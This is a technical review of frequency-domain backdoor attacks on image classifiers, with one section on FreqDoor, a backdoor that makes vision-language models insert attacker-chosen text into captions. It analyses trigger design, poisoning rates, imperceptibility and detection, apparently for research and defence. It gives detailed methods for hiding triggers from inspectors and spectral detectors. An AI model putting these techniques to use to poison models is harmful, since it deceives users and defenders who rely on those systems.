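The small accuracy losses deserve little weight, at least on the last two datasets. The PubFig test set has 800 images, so a loss of 0.88 points amounts to seven images. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of blocks that carried the trigger, clean accuracy on PubFig ranged from 81.38% to 94.38%. The top figure is well above the accuracy of the model without a backdoor. Accuracy on PubFig evidently varies between training runs by much more than any loss the backdoor causes.

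In the same experiment, the attack's success on large images depended on how many blocks contained the trigger. With the trigger in 4 of the 49 blocks, the success rate was 15.5% on ImageNet and 9.62% on PubFig. With 9 blocks, it rose to 90.63% and 99.85%. The attack also needed far fewer poisoned images than the default. A poisoning rate of 1% was enough for high attack success on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, and 0.1% was enough on CIFAR-10.

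Wang and colleagues also tried a clean-label version on CIFAR-10. They raised the trigger magnitude from 30 to 50 and first applied adversarial perturbations to the images, which make the ordinary content harder to learn from, so the network is more likely to rely on the trigger. Attack success was 97.69%, and clean accuracy was 84.90%, about two points lower than with normal training. A trigger in the middle frequency alone succeeded only 53.33% of the time, although it had worked almost perfectly when the labels were changed.

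Writing the trigger into RGB instead of U and V gave weaker results, such as 92.05% on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues suggest that frequencies are "more messy" in RGB channels. A simpler explanation is that the RGB trigger changes the pixels less. Converting U and V back to RGB amplifies the pattern, so the default trigger changes pixels by a root mean square of 2.3 levels, compared with 1.3 for the RGB trigger, based on the reported PSNR. A fair comparison would need triggers that change pixels by the same amount.

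### Choosing which coefficients to change

Wang and colleagues chose their coefficients by hand, and the choice matters. Keeping the other settings fixed, they moved the trigger to a series of single positions. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 99.94% at (28,28), 70.85% at (4,4) and only 13.72% at (8,8), where clean accuracy also fell to 82.79%. On GTSRB, attack success at the same positions was 98.73%, 44.71% and 77.11%. As with the blurred patterns that Zeng and colleagues tried, a coarse trigger may be hard for the network to distinguish from ordinary variation between photographs. But fineness cannot be the only factor, because attack success on CIFAR-10 was 84.16% at (2,6), which is coarser than (8,8).

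Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, let a trained network make the choice. They train a classifier on clean data, add one faint wave to a batch of images, and count how many the classifier now gets wrong. Repeating this for every frequency produces a Fourier heatmap, a chart of the frequencies at which a small disturbance causes the most errors. The attacker takes the most sensitive frequencies and overwrites them in the images to poison:

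$$S'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(S)\odot(1-M)+A\big)$$

Here S is one colour channel of an image, ℱ is the Fourier transform, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask M is 1 at the chosen frequencies and 0 elsewhere, and A holds the new values.

An attacker can add a value m to a frequency coefficient C or replace C with m. Adding changes the coefficient by m in every image, while replacing changes it by m − C, which depends on the image. Replacement therefore changes the pixels of each photograph by a different pattern, so a defender has no single pattern to reconstruct and subtract. The poisoned photographs do all have the same values at the chosen frequencies.

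When Hammoud and Ghanem poisoned 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the attack succeeded only 1.54% of the time. The success rate rose to 72.31% with 100 poisoned images and 99.44% with 500. On ImageNet, the attack required poisoning a larger share of the images. Its success rate was 0.17% with 0.5% of them poisoned, 87.74% with 1%, and 98.32% with 3%. Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.6 points of normal training on all four datasets and was slightly higher on CIFAR-10.

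These results don't show that a heatmap finds better frequencies than a person does. FTrojan already worked well on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, where the heatmap attack failed, although the two attacks used different networks and trigger sizes. Also, a heatmap measures how easily a wave causes errors in a network trained without it. The attacker wants a wave that a new network will learn, which is a different property, though the two may be related.

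Hammoud and Ghanem also assume a stronger attacker than Wang and colleagues. Their victim gives the attacker the training data and network architecture, and gets back a trained model. The attack still changes only images and labels. They consider using a mask computed for one architecture against another, which would suit an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network.

A third way to choose coefficients is to search for them. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* describes such an attack, called LFBA, which looks for three coefficients among roughly the lowest 18% of the spectrum, and for an amount to add to each. It minimises

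$$\sum_{x}\ell\big(f_s(T(x)),\,y_t\big)+\big\lVert D\big(T(x)-x\big)\big\rVert_2\qquad\text{with}\quad|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

T adds the candidate trigger, D is the DCT, and δ_i, which may not exceed ε, is the amount added to the i-th coefficient. The first term measures how badly the trigger fails on f_s, a stand-in classifier used because the attacker cannot see the victim's. The second term penalizes the size of the change.

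LFBA's published search algorithm is a simplified form of simulated annealing, closer to a plain random search. It draws coefficients and amounts at random, keeps a candidate only if it beats the best one so far, and uses a number called the temperature only to decide when to stop. Textbook simulated annealing also sometimes accepts a change that makes the result worse, which lets it escape from a poor solution, and it does so less often as the temperature falls.

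The algorithm includes a rough version of the inner training run that Zeng and colleagues left out. For each candidate trigger, it briefly retrains the stand-in classifier on images poisoned with that trigger, so it evaluates the trigger on a classifier that has had some chance to learn it.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, LFBA achieved 99.72% to 99.97% attack success on five datasets, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.35 points. On CIFAR-10 its attack success was 99.88%, almost the same as FTrojan's 99.82% in the same tests. Networks can therefore learn low-frequency triggers very well, even though Wang and colleagues had poor results at (4,4) and (8,8). Their tests used different networks, with one position and one fixed amount, whereas LFBA allowed a choice of three positions and varying amounts.

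Restricting the search to low frequencies, which is meant to help the trigger survive blurring and compression, did not reduce attack success or clean accuracy in this test. When the search could use the whole spectrum, attack success was no better, at 99.73%, and clean accuracy was 91.21%, compared with 92.91% under the restriction.

### Borrowing frequencies from the target class

The 3S-Attack by Yin and colleagues, from 2025, builds its trigger from features of the target class, whereas the attacks described so far give the network something new to learn. The attacker starts with an image from the target class and a preliminary classifier trained on clean data. A method called Grad-CAM marks the regions of the image that contribute most to the classifier's prediction. The attacker multiplies the image by this map, which darkens everything else, and compares the DCT of the result with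 that of the original. The coefficients that hardly change become the trigger, on the theory that they describe the part of the image the classifier relies on.

To poison another image, the attacker moves each of its selected coefficients part of the way towards the value in the target-class image:

$$F'(f)=(1-r)\,F(f)+r\,F_s(f)$$

The attacker moves F(f), the coefficient in the image being poisoned, a fraction r of the way toward F_s(f), the coefficient in the target-class image. This method falls between FTrojan's addition and Hammoud and Ghanem's overwriting. The change, r(F_s − F), again depends on the image. After transforming back to pixels, the attacker limits how much any single pixel may change.

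Enforcing the pixel limit can disturb the frequency coefficients that the attacker has just set, because cutting back individual pixels is not a linear operation. On CIFAR-10, selecting very many frequencies lowered attack success, and Yin and colleagues suggest this disturbance as the cause. The limit usually has no effect, because the trigger occupies only 1% to 5% of the spectrum and the pixel changes stay small.

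Yin and colleagues describe the comparison used to select coefficients as an absolute difference in their algorithm, but as a percentage similarity in their discussion of the settings. An absolute threshold accepts any coefficient that is close to zero in both versions, a problem that a percentage avoids. Most high-frequency coefficients of a photograph are close to zero, so with an absolute threshold the trigger could fill up with coefficients that carry little information about the target class.

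Attack success was 89.29% on CIFAR-10, 92.38% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), 94.12% on GTSRB, 96.47% on MNIST and 97.42% on Animal-10, a set of larger animal photographs. Yin and colleagues accept lower rates than those of FTrojan and LFBA in exchange for a trigger that is harder to find. Their main table doesn't report accuracy on clean images, so it doesn't show how the backdoor affected it.

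### Changing the amplitude or the phase

The Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by two numbers. The amplitude is the wave's strength, and the phase determines where its peaks fall. Edges appear where many waves line up, which depends on their phases, so an attacker can change the amplitudes and still keep the picture's outlines. DCT patterns have fixed positions, so a DCT coefficient has only a size and a sign.

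*FIBA* (2021) describes an attack on medical imaging that mixes the low-frequency amplitudes of an unrelated picture into a scan and keeps the scan's own phase. Keeping the phase leaves the outlines in place, so the attack suits models that label every pixel, for instance to mark the boundary of an organ, as well as models that label the whole image. Because of the transforms, applying the trigger takes about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as it does for three attacks that work directly on pixels.

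Mixing amplitudes amounts to

$$\tilde{A}=A_c+\alpha M\odot(A_s-A_c)$$

where A_c and A_s are the amplitudes of the clean image and the picture that supplies the trigger, M selects the frequencies, and α sets how much to mix in. The attacker then combines the new amplitudes with the clean phase and transforms back. As with 3S-Attack, this moves each image part of the way towards shared values. The pixel pattern varies even more, because the phase of the clean image decides where each change appears.

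Later tests of FIBA on CIFAR-10 disagree. Gao and colleagues measured attack success of about 99% on three networks, while the LFBA experiments gave 68.83% and Yin and colleagues found 65.85%. Trigger size doesn't fully explain the gap, since the Gao and LFBA tests changed the images by nearly the same amount. Differences in implementation may matter, since Yin and colleagues describe the attack as replacing the central frequencies, while others describe it as mixing them. FIBA's strength on ordinary photographs is therefore uncertain, which matters when interpreting comparisons that use it as a weak rival.

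DUBA, the attack by Gao and colleagues, puts the trigger in the phase, the reverse of what FIBA does. It starts with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a half-size coarse version and three sets of finer detail, for horizontal, vertical and diagonal structure. Applying the transform again to the coarse version gives the next level. The attacker mixes detail from a fixed picture (a dog's ear in the main experiments) into the second and third levels of the clean image. The attacker then applies a Fourier transform and replaces the amplitudes of the mixed image with those of the clean one, so inspecting only the amplitudes at this stage would not reveal the trigger.

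A detector based on the DCT might still notice the trigger, so Gao and colleagues add a third stage. They recognise that mixing two images after one DCT is the same as mixing their pixels, because the DCT is linear. They therefore apply the DCT twice to each image and mix on the way back, once per level, to achieve what they call deeper fusion. But two linear transforms in a row are still linear. If x_p is the image with the trigger, x_c the clean one and λ the share given to x_p at each step, the result is

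$$\lambda\big[\lambda x_p+(1-\lambda)x_c\big]+(1-\lambda)x_c=\lambda^2x_p+(1-\lambda^2)x_c$$

The published value of λ is 0.7, which makes λ² 0.49, so fading the trigger to about half its strength could replace the whole stage. Any benefit against DCT detectors comes from the trigger being fainter.

Finally, the attacker deletes parts of the trigger at random. Poisoned training images get a weaker, more heavily deleted trigger than the images used later to activate the backdoor. In Gao and colleagues' tests on four datasets and three networks, the attack succeeded 98.96% to 99.98% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Halving the usual embedding strength in the training images lowered attack success on CIFAR-10 from 99.98% to 87.92%, even with a strong trigger at the time of attack.

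### From labels to sentences

In 2026, *FreqDoor* extended amplitude mixing to vision-language models. These models have a component that analyses the image, a language model that writes the answer, and a small projector that connects the two. The user's question contains no trigger. The backdoored model inserts text chosen by the attacker into a caption or reply that otherwise fits the image, rather than giving a wrong label.

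The attacker needs much more access than someone who poisons training images. FreqDoor assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model. It trains the projector on 60% clean and 40% poisoned examples and leaves the two larger components unchanged. An additional penalty keeps the rest of the answer close in meaning to the correct one. The table gives attack success for three models on two image-captioning datasets (Flickr8k and COCO) and two datasets of questions about images (VQAv2 and OK-VQA).

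| Model | Flickr8k | COCO | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 89.6% |

On VQAv2, BLIP-2's answers scored 0.561 for clean images and 0.560 for triggered ones, with the inserted text removed. Caption scores fell more. These comparisons are between the same backdoored model with and without the trigger. The results include no scores for the three models before the attack, so they don't establish how much the backdoor training itself lowered performance.

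In another experiment, *FreqDoor* took models already trained on the full trigger and restricted the trigger to one frequency band at a time. The low band alone activated the backdoor in 50% to 56% of cases, and the middle and high bands in 4% or fewer. The high-frequency part of this trigger was extremely faint, because amplitude mixing changes a frequency in proportion to the difference between two amplitudes, and natural images have very small amplitudes at high frequencies. The experiment therefore shows where amplitude mixing puts its energy. It doesn't contradict FTrojan, because it didn't test whether these models could learn a high-frequency trigger like FTrojan's, which adds a fixed amount however weak the image is at that frequency.

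### The seven attacks compared

The last column of this table lists what each trigger was designed to evade. Several of the attacks fail to do so in tests.

| Attack | Transform | What the attacker changes | Access needed | Designed to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | DCT, colour channels | One middle and one high coefficient | Part of the training data | Human inspection, searches for a small patch |
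| FIBA | Fourier | Low-frequency amplitudes | Training data | Human inspection |
| Fourier heatmap attack | Fourier | Frequencies to which a clean network is most sensitive | Dataset, architecture and training | Human inspection, searches for a fixed pattern |
| LFBA | DCT | Three low coefficients | Part of the training data, a stand-in classifier | Human inspection, spectrum analysis |
| DUBA | Wavelet, Fourier and DCT | Detail at two wavelet levels, with clean amplitudes restored | Part of the training data | Human inspection, spectrum analysis |
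| 3S-Attack | DCT | 1% to 5% of coefficients, moved towards a target-class image | Part of the training data, a stand-in classifier | Human inspection, spectrum analysis, analysis of the model's activity |
| FreqDoor | Fourier | Amplitudes in selected bands, mostly low in effect | The whole model | Human inspection, searches for a local pattern |

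## Why do people miss changes that a network learns easily?

People checking a training set look at one picture at a time, usually without a clean copy to compare it with, and they see fine detail poorly, especially fine differences in colour. A network works from exact pixel values, and during training it receives the same trigger in many different pictures that share a label. A pattern too faint for a person to notice can therefore be among the most regular features of the data.

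### How much does a trigger change each pixel?

In the RGB variant of FTrojan, the attacker adds 30 to two DCT coefficients in each colour channel of a 32 by 32 image. The orthonormal DCT scales each of the pattern's two cosines by 1/4, so one coefficient changes a pixel by at most

$$30\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=1.875$$

levels out of 255. The two together can change it by up to 3.75 levels, but most pixels change by much less. Because the transform preserves energy, the mean squared change over the 1,024 pixels is

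$$\frac{30^2+30^2}{1024}=\frac{1800}{1024}\approx 1.76$$

PSNR compares this with the square of the largest possible pixel value:

$$10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{1.76}\approx 45.7\ \text{decibels}$$

Wang and colleagues report the same figure, 45.7, for this variant on CIFAR-10.

The constant printed in the paper, 2/√N instead of √(2/N), would not give this result. Using it to build the pattern would double every pixel change and lower PSNR to 39.7 decibels. Using it to compute the coefficients, and then inverting that transform exactly, would halve every pixel change and raise PSNR to 51.7 decibels. The constant is therefore probably a misprint.

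### What the eye loses

Vision scientists often test eyesight with striped patterns called gratings, lowering the contrast until a person can no longer detect the stripes. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the lowest contrast the person can detect. The contrast sensitivity function shows how sensitivity changes with the fineness of the stripes. *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels* traces this function to the first researchers who applied Fourier analysis to eyesight. In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) combined data from 18 studies into one model of it. Sensitivity depends on the pattern's fineness, colour and size, the brightness of the background, and how far the pattern lies from the point the person is looking at.

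Fineness here means cycles per degree of visual angle. In the five people measured in *Population receptive field (pRF) measurements of chromatic responses in human visual cortex*, sensitivity to brightness patterns peaked at 2 cycles per degree, in the middle of the range tested, while sensitivity to colour patterns was highest for the coarsest ones and fell as the patterns became finer. *What is visible across the visual field?* reports that people can also make out finer brightness patterns than colour patterns at the centre of vision, and that sensitivity declines exponentially beyond a certain fineness.

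Changing colour instead of brightness helps hide a pattern only if the pattern is fine. *An image-computable spatio-chromatic receptive field model of the midget retinal ganglion cell* explains that people lose sensitivity to red-green gratings faster than to brightness gratings as the stripes get finer, but detect coarse red-green gratings more easily than coarse brightness ones. The default version of FTrojan is harder to see because its pattern is fine and lies in the colour channels. A smooth trigger that changed only colour would not have this advantage, though one that changed brightness would have a small advantage because sensitivity to brightness also drops when patterns are coarse.

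A trigger looks finer when the image is displayed smaller. At a viewing distance of 57 centimetres, one centimetre on the screen spans one degree of visual angle. The finest pattern in a CIFAR-10 image has about 16 cycles from edge to edge, so it has about 16 cycles per degree when the image is one centimetre wide. When the image is eight centimetres wide, the pattern has about 2 cycles per degree, where sensitivity to brightness patterns peaked in the five-person study. People inspecting such tiny images will probably enlarge them. A photograph 224 pixels wide holds seven FTrojan blocks side by side, so the same pattern has about 108 cycles across the photograph, or about 14 per degree when the photograph is eight centimetres wide.

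These measurements use simple patterns on plain backgrounds. In a photograph, existing texture can mask a faint pattern, so a ripple that shows in a clear sky may be invisible in grass. Ashraf and colleagues note that models that predict which differences people can see in real pictures have to combine masking with contrast sensitivity.

### What image-quality scores measure

Papers on backdoor triggers usually report image-similarity scores instead of testing whether people can see the trigger. Besides PSNR, many use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions and equals 1 for identical images. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* reports both scores for a BadNets patch, FTrojan and its own low-frequency attack, LFBA, using 500 test images from each dataset, including CelebA, a collection of celebrity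 faces.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: PSNR | CIFAR-10: SSIM | CelebA: PSNR | CelebA: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 36.67 | 0.9763 | 32.50 | 0.9951 |
| FTrojan | 41.16 | 0.9946 | 42.25 | 0.9904 |
| LFBA | 44.31 | 0.9971 | 46.27 | 0.9953 |

LFBA has the best scores in every column. But on CelebA, the patch has a higher SSIM than FTrojan and almost the same SSIM as LFBA, because SSIM averages over the whole picture and a small patch leaves nearly all of it unchanged, however obvious the patch is. PSNR can be low even when a picture looks much the same. WaNet, an attack that bends images slightly so that people will not notice, scores only 19.30 decibels on CIFAR-10, far below the patch, because bending an image changes many pixel values.

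PSNR also gives red, green and blue equal weight and ignores how poorly the eye sees fine colour patterns. Wang and colleagues chose the U and V channels to make FTrojan harder to see, and they state that this version scores better than the RGB version. But its PSNR is worse on all four colour datasets, with 40.9 decibels against 45.7 on CIFAR-10. The RGB version adds the same pattern to all three channels, which makes it a pure brightness ripple. It changes the pixels less, but people detect brightness changes best at fine scales. PSNR doesn't account for this, so Wang and colleagues may well be right that the UV version is harder to see.

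Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured a PSNR of 23.8 decibels with a white patch of four by four pixels, whereas the LFBA tests gave 36.67. The first patch therefore changed the image about 19 times as much, in energy, as the second. For FTrojan on ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues report a PSNR of 37.7 and an SSIM of only 0.727. By the standard SSIM formula, a fine pattern of that strength should score above 0.8 even on a flat background, where it lowers SSIM most, so a software setting may have reduced the reported score.

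### Did anyone ask people to look?

Wang and colleagues call measuring visual quality an open problem. They judged from sample images that changes of up to 100 in middle- and high-frequency coefficients cause no identifiable abnormality, but they report no test with human observers. The LFBA paper's measures for "human inspection" are PSNR, SSIM and a score computed from neural-network features. Hammoud and Ghanem describe the smooth trigger as "smooth but visible", which agrees with the objection by Gao and colleagues, but they give no measurement either.

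Researchers working on other backdoor attacks have tested whether people can spot poisoned images. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 participants were told what triggers typically look like, then looked for the one poisoned image in each group of five. The test used 200 groups from each dataset. The participants did no better than random guessing, which would pick the wrong image 80% of the time.

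*Megatron* (2024) describes a stricter comparison, in which volunteers saw the clean and poisoned images side by side and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. More than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9. In a second test, the volunteers had to pick the malicious image from each pair. Seeing both versions makes a faint change easier to find, but someone checking a downloaded dataset rarely has the original.

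A third study, *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023), tested instead whether the trigger looked plausible. Its trigger is a visible object that suits the scene, such as a harness. Forty participants tried to tell pictures with an added harness from pictures that had always contained one.

All three studies were mainly about other triggers. The invisibility of FTrojan and LFBA triggers is still inferred from scores and sample pictures. This is reasonable for changes of one or two brightness levels, but a proper test would show people the images at several sizes, since enlarging them could make the pattern easier to see.

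### Why a faint pattern can stand out in a dataset

How easily a network learns a change depends less on the size of the change than on how it compares with the ordinary differences between images. If a property already varies widely between photographs, a small shift in it is hard to distinguish from chance. Yang and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula and derived their Checkerboard trigger from it.

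We represent an image as a list of pixel values, x. The covariance matrix of clean images, Σ, records how much each pixel varies and how each pair of pixels varies together. Adding a fixed trigger δ at strength α to every image shifts the average image by αδ but leaves the covariance unchanged, because every image shifts by the same amount.

Now reduce each image to a single number by multiplying its pixels by a list of weights w and adding up the results. The Fisher discriminant ratio, a standard measure of how well such a number separates two groups, is the squared distance between the group averages divided by the sum of the variances within the groups:

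$$\frac{(\alpha\,w^\top\delta)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w}$$

The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, and they give

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ divides each part of the trigger by the natural variation in its direction.

For example, suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels, each with a standard deviation of 50 levels, and their correlation is 0.9, so they are usually light or dark together. Brightening both by 10 levels gives a ratio of about 0.02. Brightening one and darkening the other by 10 gives 0.4, which is 19 times as much, although each pixel changes by the same amount. The second ratio is larger because pictures often differ in overall brightness, but neighbouring pixels seldom differ much from each other.

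The same reasoning applies to frequencies. If the coefficients vary independently, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is the sum of the trigger's squared coefficients, each divided by that coefficient's variance among clean images. In CIFAR-10, power at 16 cycles, the finest pattern along an axis, is about 1/1,800 of the power at one cycle. By this measure, a change at 16 cycles counts about 1,800 times as much as a change of the same size at one cycle.

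To apply the formula exactly, an attacker would need to estimate Σ from data. Yang and colleagues instead assume that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. They also restrict the trigger to brightness by using the same pattern in all three colour channels. For patterns that use the full permitted strength at every pixel, maximising the formula then means maximising the squared differences between neighbours. A checkerboard reaches this maximum because every pixel has the opposite sign from the pixels above, below and beside it.

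The formula compares clean images with a collection in which every image carries the trigger. A real poisoned training set contains only a few such images, so Yang and colleagues use separate experiments to test whether a network learns to connect the pattern with the target label.

### Does separability predict what networks learn?

Yang and colleagues compared several patterns under the same conditions on CIFAR-10. For each pattern, they altered 20 images of the target class by at most 10 levels and left the labels unchanged. The middle column below gives each pattern's total squared difference between neighbouring pixels as a share of the checkerboard's, calculated by counting pairs of pixels. The salt-and-pepper pattern sets each pixel to light or dark at random.

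| Pattern | Neighbour differences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, single pixels | 100% | 95.72% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 50% | 84.01% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 50% | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard, blocks of two by two | 48% | 33.93% |
| Salt-and-pepper | about 50% | 4.15% |

The most successful pattern is the one we would expect from the argument. But the other four have almost the same score, and their success rates range from 4% to 84%. Regularity may explain part of this. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole picture, so it can pick up a repeating pattern anywhere, whereas salt-and-pepper noise looks different in every place. Regularity would not explain why the success rate for vertical stripes is 26 points higher than for horizontal ones.

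Colour is a bigger problem for the formula. Yang and colleagues estimated Σ from all 50,000 clean training images and searched for the pattern with the highest separability. When they required the pattern to be the same in all channels, the result resembled an irregular checkerboard and succeeded 93.48% of the time. When they let the channels differ, the resulting pattern succeeded only 10.23% of the time. The second search still included every pattern that is the same in all channels, so separability gives no reason to expect a worse trigger. Yang and colleagues suggest that colour patterns with little natural variation may not give networks a stable cue. This is plausible, but the formula does not include that condition.

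Random shifts of the training images raise another difficulty for the formula, which depends on the average change to the images. Yang and colleagues used standard spatial augmentation, which usually moves and mirrors images at random. Moving a checkerboard sideways by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so the average change over many such moves is close to zero. The networks learned the trigger anyway, presumably by responding to the alternation between light and dark regardless of which squares were light.

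Wang and colleagues moved a trigger of fixed size through nine DCT positions, which provides an independent test. The second column below gives estimates of separability relative to position (4,4), based on the CIFAR-10 power law (exponent 2.70). These estimates are rough because the trigger was in the colour channels and GTSRB may have a different exponent.

| Position | Estimated separability | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, GTSRB |
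|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | 1 | 70.85% | 44.71% |
| (2,6) | 1.4 | 84.16% | 81.49% |
| (8,8) | 6.5 | 13.72% | 77.11% |
| (12,12) | 19 | 90.36% | 96.65% |
| (12,16) | 30 | 99.36% | 91.75% |
| (8,20) | 37 | 96.91% | 94.63% |
| (20,20) | 77 | 99.71% | 95.21% |
| (24,24) | 126 | 99.58% | 94.27% |
| (28,28) | 191 | 99.94% | 98.73% |

Apart from (8,8) on CIFAR-10, the figures broadly follow the prediction. All positions from (12,12) onwards give success above 90%, and the three coarsest give less on both datasets. Position (8,8) should be easier to learn than (4,4) or (2,6), and on GTSRB it did beat (4,4), but on CIFAR-10 its success was only 13.72%. The table has one figure for each position and does not show how much results vary between training runs, so the 13.72% could come from a single run that went badly. Repeating the experiment would show whether it did.

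The losses in clean accuracy also fit the argument. On CIFAR-10, triggers at the three coarsest positions lowered it by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points, while those from (20,20) upwards lowered it by 1.2 points or less. On GTSRB, the coarsest triggers lowered it by 1.4 to 2.6 points and those from (20,20) upwards by about 0.6. The blurred smooth triggers caused similar losses.

### Why low-frequency triggers can still work

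LFBA works about as well as FTrojan on CIFAR-10, even though its smooth trigger has low separability, which taken alone suggests it should be weak. It also changes the image less, with a root mean square change of about 1.6 levels (calculated from its PSNR) compared with FTrojan's 2.2 in the same tests. A network can therefore learn a trigger with low separability even when the changes are small.

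One reason is that the attacker in LFBA changes the labels of the poisoned images, so the network can fit them only by learning the trigger or by memorising them one by one. In a clean-label attack the labels stay correct, so the network can fit the images from their ordinary content, and the trigger must be much more distinctive for the network to learn it.

FTrojan's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that how much a trigger's frequency matters depends on how strongly the labels push the network towards the trigger. The middle-frequency trigger almost always worked when the attacker changed labels, but only about half the time in the clean-label version, which leaves labels unchanged. The high-frequency trigger's success rate fell much less, from 99.90% to 94.89%.

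LFBA's success also depends on the trigger's strength. On GTSRB, its success rate fell below 20% when the limit on the change to each coefficient was very small. At a higher limit, it was 77% with one altered coefficient and 92.8% with four. A large enough change to a single coefficient brought it close to 100%. We would expect this if the trigger has to exceed the natural variation at its frequency.

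The optimised smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues also benefits from what a trained classifier has already learned about the classes. The covariance matrix contains no labels, so it cannot reflect this advantage. The blurred patterns lacked the advantage and did much worse, although a difference in strength may account for some of the gap.

How easily a network learns a given pattern also depends on the images and on the network itself. Checkerboard reached 100% on CelebA with 20 poisoned images out of 162,770. Yang and colleagues suggest that the smooth backgrounds of face photographs make the pattern stand out. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, whose images are larger and more textured, a stronger trigger in 520 images reached 83.76%. Both results are consistent with the separability argument.

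The same trigger on the same images can work much better on one network than on another, so the images and trigger alone don't explain the difference. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 98.83% of the time on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 35.77% of the time on ViT-Small, a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With 100 poisoned images, the success rate on ViT-Small rose to 53.58%. ViT-Small also did worse on clean images, and Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides to learn either the ordinary task or the backdoor.

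### Which part of a trigger the network uses

Rao, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, separated four existing triggers into their frequency components. BadNets and IAD are visible, and IAD generates a different pattern for each image. WaNet and ISSBA are designed to be invisible, and ISSBA hides a string of text in the image.

In the first experiment, networks trained on images reduced to either their coarse or their fine content. With clean images, the networks generalised from the coarse content but mostly memorised the training set when given only the fine content. With poisoned images, the fine content was enough for the networks to learn the backdoor quickly. The coarse content was enough only for the visible triggers, which strongly change that content.

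In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues kept each picture whole but inserted only the low frequencies of the trigger's change, or only the middle and high frequencies. Either part produced a working backdoor for the visible triggers, but only the middle and high frequencies did for the invisible ones.

They then replaced these triggers with fixed random noise in either the low or the high frequencies and varied its strength. High-frequency noise gave high attack success at a strength of 0.06. Low-frequency noise needed a strength of 0.8, about 13 times as much, and success was still lower. Part of that gap may come from the number of coefficients in each band. If the bands were the same as in the first experiment, the high band contained 441 coefficients of a 32 by 32 image and the low band 121, so noise of equal strength had more total energy in the high band. Correcting for this still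 leaves a ratio of about seven.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, random noise succeeded as a trigger only 0.64% of the time. They spread the noise over all frequencies and added it to only 20 images, without changing any labels. The two results are compatible, and they show that whether a network can learn a pattern depends heavily on how the attacker poisoned the data.

Rao and colleagues attribute the difference between frequencies to how closely each is tied to the label. The coarse content of a picture largely determines its label, so a coarse trigger competes with information the network already uses. Fine content is less closely tied to the label, so a fine trigger has less competition. Yang and colleagues' argument depends only on how much images vary. For ordinary photographs, the two explanations usually lead to the same prediction. A test could distinguish them by using a low-frequency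 pattern that varies little between photographs, or one that varies widely but is unrelated to the classes. Neither study includes such a test.

Rao and colleagues also used their finding to hide visible triggers. They computed the change that a BadNets patch makes to an image and kept only the part in the finest quarter of the DCT coefficients. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 99.99% to 99.82%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.54% to 94.79%. On CelebA, attack success stayed above 99.9%, though clean accuracy fell by 1.86 points. The network could therefore learn the backdoor from fine traces of the patch, without the coarse changes that make the patch easy for a person to see.

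## Can these triggers still be detected?

A defender who can tell triggered images from clean ones can reject the triggered ones and leave the rest unaltered, unlike Februus, which alters every image it receives. But a detector may also reject some clean images by mistake. When triggers are rare, even a low rate of these false alarms can mean that most rejected images are clean. Suppose one incoming image in 1,000 has a trigger, and a detector rejects 98% of triggered images and 2% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 images, it rejects 98 of the 100 triggered ones and 1,998 clean ones.

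Some detectors examine images, either before training or once the model is in use. Others examine the trained model for signs of a backdoor.

### A detector trained on spectra

Zeng and colleagues built a detector that identifies images with ordinary triggers by their excess fine detail. A defender can train it using only clean images.

1. The defender disturbs copies of clean images by pasting on a white or coloured rectangle, adding random noise, drawing a shadow, or faintly blending in another picture.
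2. The defender applies the DCT to the clean and disturbed images.
3. A small network learns to tell the two kinds of spectrum apart.
4. The defender applies the DCT to each new image and rejects the image if the network classifies its spectrum as disturbed.

The disturbances imitate the ways attackers add triggers, but none copies a trigger used in the tests. The detector also needs no access to the classifier it protects.

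A detector trained on DCT coefficients caught 98.5% of triggered images on average, over 20 combinations of trigger and dataset. Its lowest rate was 90.50%, for BadNets on CIFAR-10. A detector trained on pixels caught only 1.38% of those images.

The average may somewhat overstate how well the CIFAR-10 detector would catch new triggers, because Zeng and colleagues compared eight designs and chose the simplest one that did well against all the triggers in the comparison. A version with five convolutional layers caught 77.33% of BadNets images, while the chosen version, with six, caught 90.50%. Triggers were easier to detect in large images. A linear model was enough for face photographs 224 pixels wide, probably because a larger image has more high-frequency coefficients in which traces can show up.

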